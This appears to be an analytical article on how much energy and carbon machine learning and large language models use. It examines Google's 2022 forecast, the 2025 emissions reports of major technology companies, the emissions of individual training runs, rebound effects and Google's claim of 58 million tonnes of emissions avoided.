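The main evidence for the forecast was that machine learning's share of Google's energy use had stayed about the same for three years. The researchers estimated it like this:

1. They measured the energy used by all of Google's TPUs and GPUs, with their dedicated servers, network equipment and data-centre overhead. Nearly all training and most inference ran on these machines.
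2. Some inference ran on ordinary processors. The researchers found out how much processor time went to machine-learning software and converted it to energy with readings from power sensors.
3. They divided the sum by Google's total energy use for the week.

Machine learning accounted for an estimated 10–15% of Google's energy use in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and about two-fifths of that was for training. It also accounted for 70–80% of the company's floating-point operations in those weeks, so its chips used far less energy per operation than the rest. The energy estimate may be slightly too high, because some of the software also had other uses and the method may count some processors twice.

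Machine learning's energy use can grow while its share of Google's total stays the same, because the total is growing. Patterson and colleagues took the stable share as a strong sign that energy use was not "skyrocketing". Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) puts Google's electricity use in 2025 at roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level, which implies about 12.5 TWh in 2019. Google's total therefore rose by nearly a quarter in 2020 alone, and machine learning's energy use must have risen about as fast to keep its share. The published figures would also fit a rise in that share from 10% to 15%, which would have increased machine learning's energy use by half even if Google's total had not grown.

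The researchers also compared single training runs with company totals, and found that training GPT-3 took about 0.012% of Microsoft's energy for 2020. At Google, however, all training that year used an estimated 0.6–0.9 TWh, enough for about 500 to 700 runs the size of GPT-3's. Google used 15.4 TWh in total, of which 10–15% went to machine learning, and two-fifths of that share went to training.

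Their other evidence was that the energy use of data centres worldwide grew by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while their computing capacity grew by 550%. Much of that saving came from moving work from small, inefficient data centres to large cloud ones, which a company can do only once. According to a United Nations report cited in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026), data centres used enough electricity in 2025 to rank 11th among countries.

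Training took about 4–6% of Google's energy in 2020. Google has not published a comparable share for later years, but we can make a rough estimate from its total energy use. For training to use no more energy in 2025 than in 2020, its share would have had to fall to about 1.4–2.1%. That is very unlikely, because Google attributes most of its growth in this period to AI.

Cleaner electricity did not offset the growth in Google's energy use. ESG Dive reports that carbon-free energy supplied about 65% of Google's electricity in 2025, by the company's hourly method. The figure for 2020 was 67%. The forecast depended on everyone adopting Google's four practices. Google follows them more fully than most companies, so a failure to adopt them does not explain why its energy use kept growing.

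### Google's emissions in 2025

Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, the largest increase in its history, but its operational emissions fell by 2% (Brandt, 2026). In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Kate Brandt, the company's chief sustainability officer, wrote that this proves Google can decouple its growth from its carbon footprint.

The 2% fall depends on market-based accounting. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives electricity emissions of 2.8 million tonnes by that method and 15.1 million by the location-based method. Location-based emissions were about 347 grams per kWh, almost the same as the year before, so the total must have grown about as fast as electricity use.

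Google's electricity use also looks less favourable when it is matched with carbon-free supply hour by hour. On this measure, about 34% of its electricity in 2024 and 35% in 2025 did not come from carbon-free sources. Because total use grew so much, the electricity from other sources rose from about 11 TWh to 15 TWh, or by roughly 40%.

Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, mainly from making computing hardware and constructing data centres. These emissions count in full in the year of purchase. They are the least certain of Google's figures, because suppliers provided the data for only about 7% of Alphabet's emissions from capital goods such as servers and buildings. Alphabet estimated the rest from models, averages and spending.

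News reports disagree about whether Google's total emissions rose by 16% or 18%, probably because the company calculates its footprint in two ways:

- The 18% rise is in the emissions that count towards Google's climate targets, about 14.5 million tonnes. This total leaves out food and some other purchases, and gives credit for certificates that cover part of the suppliers' electricity.
- Holmberg reports a 16% rise and a total of 18.8 million tonnes, which matches the full inventory that Ernst & Young reviewed.

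By either measure, emissions were more than 80% higher than in 2019. Google's target for 2030 is to halve them.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Other companies' totals show similar growth. The table uses each company's full inventory, with market-based accounting for the totals.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting year | 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 2025 |
| Electricity (TWh) | 43.6 | 37.0 | Not published |
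| Electricity emissions, location-based (million tonnes) | 15.1 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| Electricity emissions, market-based (million tonnes) | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Total emissions (million tonnes) | 18.8 | 21.1 | 80.8 |
| Rise in total over the year | 16% | 27% | 16% |

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) shows that the company's electricity use rose from 10.8 TWh in its 2020 financial year to 37.0 TWh in 2025. Location-based emissions rose less, from 4.3 to 12.0 million tonnes, because the grids it used became cleaner. Total emissions rose by 62%.

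Microsoft's market-based electricity emissions rose more than tenfold in one year, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) attributes much of the increase to the company's decision to stop relying on certificates from existing renewable projects. Location-based emissions, which are a better guide to what happened, rose by 21% that year.

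Google and Microsoft both say they matched all their electricity use with renewable energy, yet each still reports nearly 3 million tonnes of electricity emissions. A company can match its worldwide consumption by buying extra clean energy in one region, but under the market-based rules it cannot use American certificates to cancel emissions in Asia. Asia accounts for about two-thirds of Google's remaining electricity emissions and three-quarters of Microsoft's.

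Amazon's total emissions are a poor measure of its language models' footprint, because they include delivery vans, aircraft and warehouses. Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* notes that Amazon does not publish separate emissions for its cloud business. Amazon's market-based electricity emissions rose by 34% in 2025, partly because of data centres and partly because of electric vehicles and buildings.

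Amazon does not disclose its electricity use, but Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for the company allows a rough estimate. If Amazon's grids had about the same carbon intensity as Google's and Microsoft's, its 21.8 million tonnes of emissions would correspond to around 63–67 TWh.

Meta publishes its figures later in the year than the others. Meta's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025) puts its 2024 electricity emissions at 5.97 million tonnes by the location-based method, about 4,400 times the 1,358 tonnes reported by the market-based method.

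Amazon expects its data-centre construction to raise emissions for years, according to *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026). Microsoft's chief sustainability officer would not directly reaffirm that the company is on track to become carbon negative by 2030.

The companies' emissions are growing, and data centres are a large part of the reason. But none of these totals separates language models from web search, video, office software or the work of cloud customers, so they do not show how much of the growth comes from chatbots or from training.

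### Emissions from later training runs

Figures for single training runs show the carbon footprint of language models more directly. Google and Meta published most of those in the table, and the last two are outside estimates from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

| Model | Year | Training emissions (tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 552 |
| GLaM | 2021 | 40 |
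| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 271 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 173 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 291 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 2025 | 1,999 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2023 | about 5,200 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 2025 | about 73,000 |

Until 2023, the published figures supported Google's forecast that emissions would shrink. Training PaLM took about eight times as many operations as training GPT-3 but emitted half as much carbon, because Google used newer chips at its Oklahoma site and counted its clean-energy purchases there.

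Llama 3.1 405B broke the pattern, emitting 16 times as much as GPT-3 and taking about 115 times as many operations to train. By this rough comparison, emissions per operation had fallen about sevenfold in four years, but the growth in model size and training text far outweighed that improvement.

The lower figure for Llama 4 is partly a real saving, because Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models with only 17 billion active parameters. But Meta also used Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters, as a teacher during their training, and the 1,999 tonnes do not include Behemoth's emissions.

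Estimates for the largest models are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 14 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. If Grok 4 had the same emissions per operation as Llama, its training would have emitted about 124,000 tonnes, well above Stanford's figure. Both estimates are over 100 times GPT-3's emissions.

Training one model like Grok 4 would emit as much as training GPT-3 130 or more times. This does not by itself prove that the field's total emissions have grown, because developers could be training fewer models, but they would have to train far fewer to offset such a large increase.

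### What companies no longer publish

Developers have become more secretive about training as competition has increased. OpenAI shared data for the GPT-3 calculation, but in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, hardware and training computation. Google published emissions for GLaM and PaLM but not for its Gemini models. It still publishes them for Gemma, its family of smaller open models, including about 1,500 tonnes for Gemma 3. Meta published emissions for each generation of Llama up to Llama 4.

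In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Sasha Luccioni, Boris Gamazaychikov, Emma Strubell and a colleague found that developers' direct disclosure of such data peaked in 2022 and then declined. They also found that in May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Another 14% went to models whose developers had released enough for outsiders to measure the models' energy use, and only 2% to models with published environmental data. OpenRouter's customers are not typical chatbot users, but the most popular chatbots also run on closed models.

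Few developers have followed Patterson and colleagues' advice to publish these figures, which makes the 2022 forecast hard to test.

Company-level disclosure is also uneven. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports that there is no common standard and that no law requires companies to disclose many of the relevant figures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but for regulators rather than the public. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranks Meta first for transparency and Amazon last, with Google and Microsoft in between. Microsoft recently began publishing electricity and water use for individual data-centre locations.

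Only Meta publishes how much water is used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculates that this is about 24 times what Meta's data centres use directly. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar at other companies.

Gamazaychikov expects pressure for better data to come from the technology companies' business customers, since he sees little chance of regulation soon.

### Does efficiency lead to more use?

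In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new uses. Economists now call the extra use a rebound. If it cancels half the expected saving, the rebound is 50%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

Google's practices differ in how much rebound they should cause. A better model or chip lets the company answer a request with less electricity and fewer machines, so it can charge less or offer more for the same money. Reducing a data centre's overhead saves only electricity, which is a smaller part of the cost. Moving to a cleaner grid doesn't necessarily make computing cheaper, so it should cause little rebound.

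The growth of Google's computing is consistent with a strong rebound. Elsworth and colleagues reported that Google's data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. Electricity use rose 2.8-fold between 2020 and 2025, so computing must have grown about 17-fold. If Google had kept computing at its 2020 level, its electricity use would have fallen by more than 80%.

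This does not prove that efficiency caused the growth. Some of the growth would have happened with less efficient machines, because language models also became far more useful, investors put a lot of money into them, and companies added them to products whose users had not asked for them.

More direct evidence on prices comes from economists led by Mert Demirer, who used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud to estimate how customers respond when a model becomes cheaper. They found that a 1% lower price raised use by slightly more than 1%, and concluded that there was limited scope for the Jevons paradox. But an increase of that size could still cancel out energy savings. If a new method halves both the energy and the price of each token, and use then doubles, total energy use stays the same.

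The estimate probably overstates the rebound for the market as a whole, because some customers switch from competing models and would have used energy anyway. But it may understate the long-term effect, because companies need time to create products that only cheap models make possible.

### How much growth cancels a 33-fold gain?

Google cut the energy used per median Gemini prompt 33-fold in one year. Total energy is the number of prompts multiplied by the energy per prompt, so the number of prompts would also have to grow 33-fold to cancel the saving. For that to happen within the same year, use would have to grow by 34% every month, or double about every ten weeks.

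Few services grow that fast for a whole year. But if use keeps growing and efficiency stops improving, even moderate growth eventually cancels the earlier gain.

| Growth in use each year | Time to cancel a 33-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8.6 years |
| 2 times | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years |

The gain disappears much sooner if requests also become more demanding. Suppose each user of a service originally sent one prompt a day, which used 7.9 Wh. Each prompt now uses 0.24 Wh, but the user sends three a day, for a total of 0.72 Wh, and also starts about one agent session. Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat, or about 6.5 Wh here. The daily total is 7.2 Wh, so about four requests a day cancel over 90% of the saving from a 33-fold gain.

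New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that the company's data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. At 0.24 Wh per median prompt, that would be enough for about 135 billion extra prompts a day, or 16 for every person on Earth. Most of the increase must have come from something other than median prompts, such as training, longer answers, video, AI in other Google products or the company's cloud customers.

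### Would emissions be higher without the practices?

Critics care more about the companies' total footprint than about efficiency. Joshi (2026), in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, accuses Google of "efficiency-washing", or using efficiency figures to play down its growing consumption. He argues that if AI infrastructure is growing faster than grids are getting cleaner, Google should stop building it.

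The usual reply is that demand would have grown anyway, and that the same services on older technology would have produced far more emissions. The second claim is certainly true. The first depends on how much computing Google would have used if each unit still needed as much electricity as in 2020. Efficiency has lowered Google's electricity use if computing would have grown more than 2.8-fold in five years under those conditions, and raised it if computing would have grown less.

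Nobody can observe how much electricity Google would have used without these practices. Growth of 2.8-fold in five years is about 23% a year, roughly the rate at which Google was already expanding before chatbots became popular. Google could probably have afforded this much growth without better chips, so the practices may well have reduced its electricity use. But it is unlikely to have bought enough older machines for a 17-fold expansion, so the saving is much smaller than a comparison at today's level of use suggests.

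### The claim of 58 million tonnes avoided

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that efficient hardware, efficient software and clean-energy purchases avoided over 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. Brandt adds that the company's footprint would otherwise have been five times larger. The two figures agree, since adding 58 million tonnes to the actual footprint of 14.5 million gives 72.5 million, which is five times the actual footprint.

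Google calculates avoided emissions by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action. According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, that scenario has no clean-energy contracts and none of Google's efficiency work since 2018. The published totals give a rough idea of what it involves:

1. Clean-energy purchases lowered Google's electricity emissions from 15.1 million tonnes to 2.8 million, a reduction of about 12 million.
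2. That leaves about 46 million tonnes for other measures, mainly more efficient hardware and software.
3. If all of this came from saved electricity at 347 grams per kWh, it would represent about 130 TWh, three times what Google actually used.

The third step sets an upper limit, because some of the 46 million tonnes would come from manufacturing extra machines. Even so, the scenario assumes that Google would have provided all its 2025 services with far less efficient technology, whatever the cost. In reality, it would have offered less AI or offered it later.

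The 2018 baseline also gives Google credit for improvements that any competitor would have made. No company would choose to run a large language model on 2018 technology in 2025. Google acknowledges that it counts actions taken "as part of normal operations" as well as those meant to meet its climate goals. A comparison with the chips and software that other companies could buy in 2025 would give a smaller but more meaningful saving.

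Avoided emissions also increase as a company grows. If a company emits 10 million tonnes and claims to have avoided 40 million, doubling all its services would raise its emissions to 20 million and its claim to 80 million. The claim would look more impressive even though the company was doing more damage to the climate. Brandt points out that the emissions avoided in 2025 were seven times Google's entire footprint in 2019, but the company could not have avoided so much without its enormous growth since then.

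Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, setting the company's emissions against an "illustrative counterfactual scenario" without measures such as carbon-free electricity, sustainable fuels and more efficient Xbox consoles. It does not list more efficient AI chips or models among these measures, so the comparison relies less on guessing how much computing Microsoft would have done with older technology.

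Google also claims that nine of its products helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. The products include Nest thermostats, Waymo's self-driving cars and fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps. None of the nine is a chatbot, so the claimed reductions do not offset the footprint of the company's language models.
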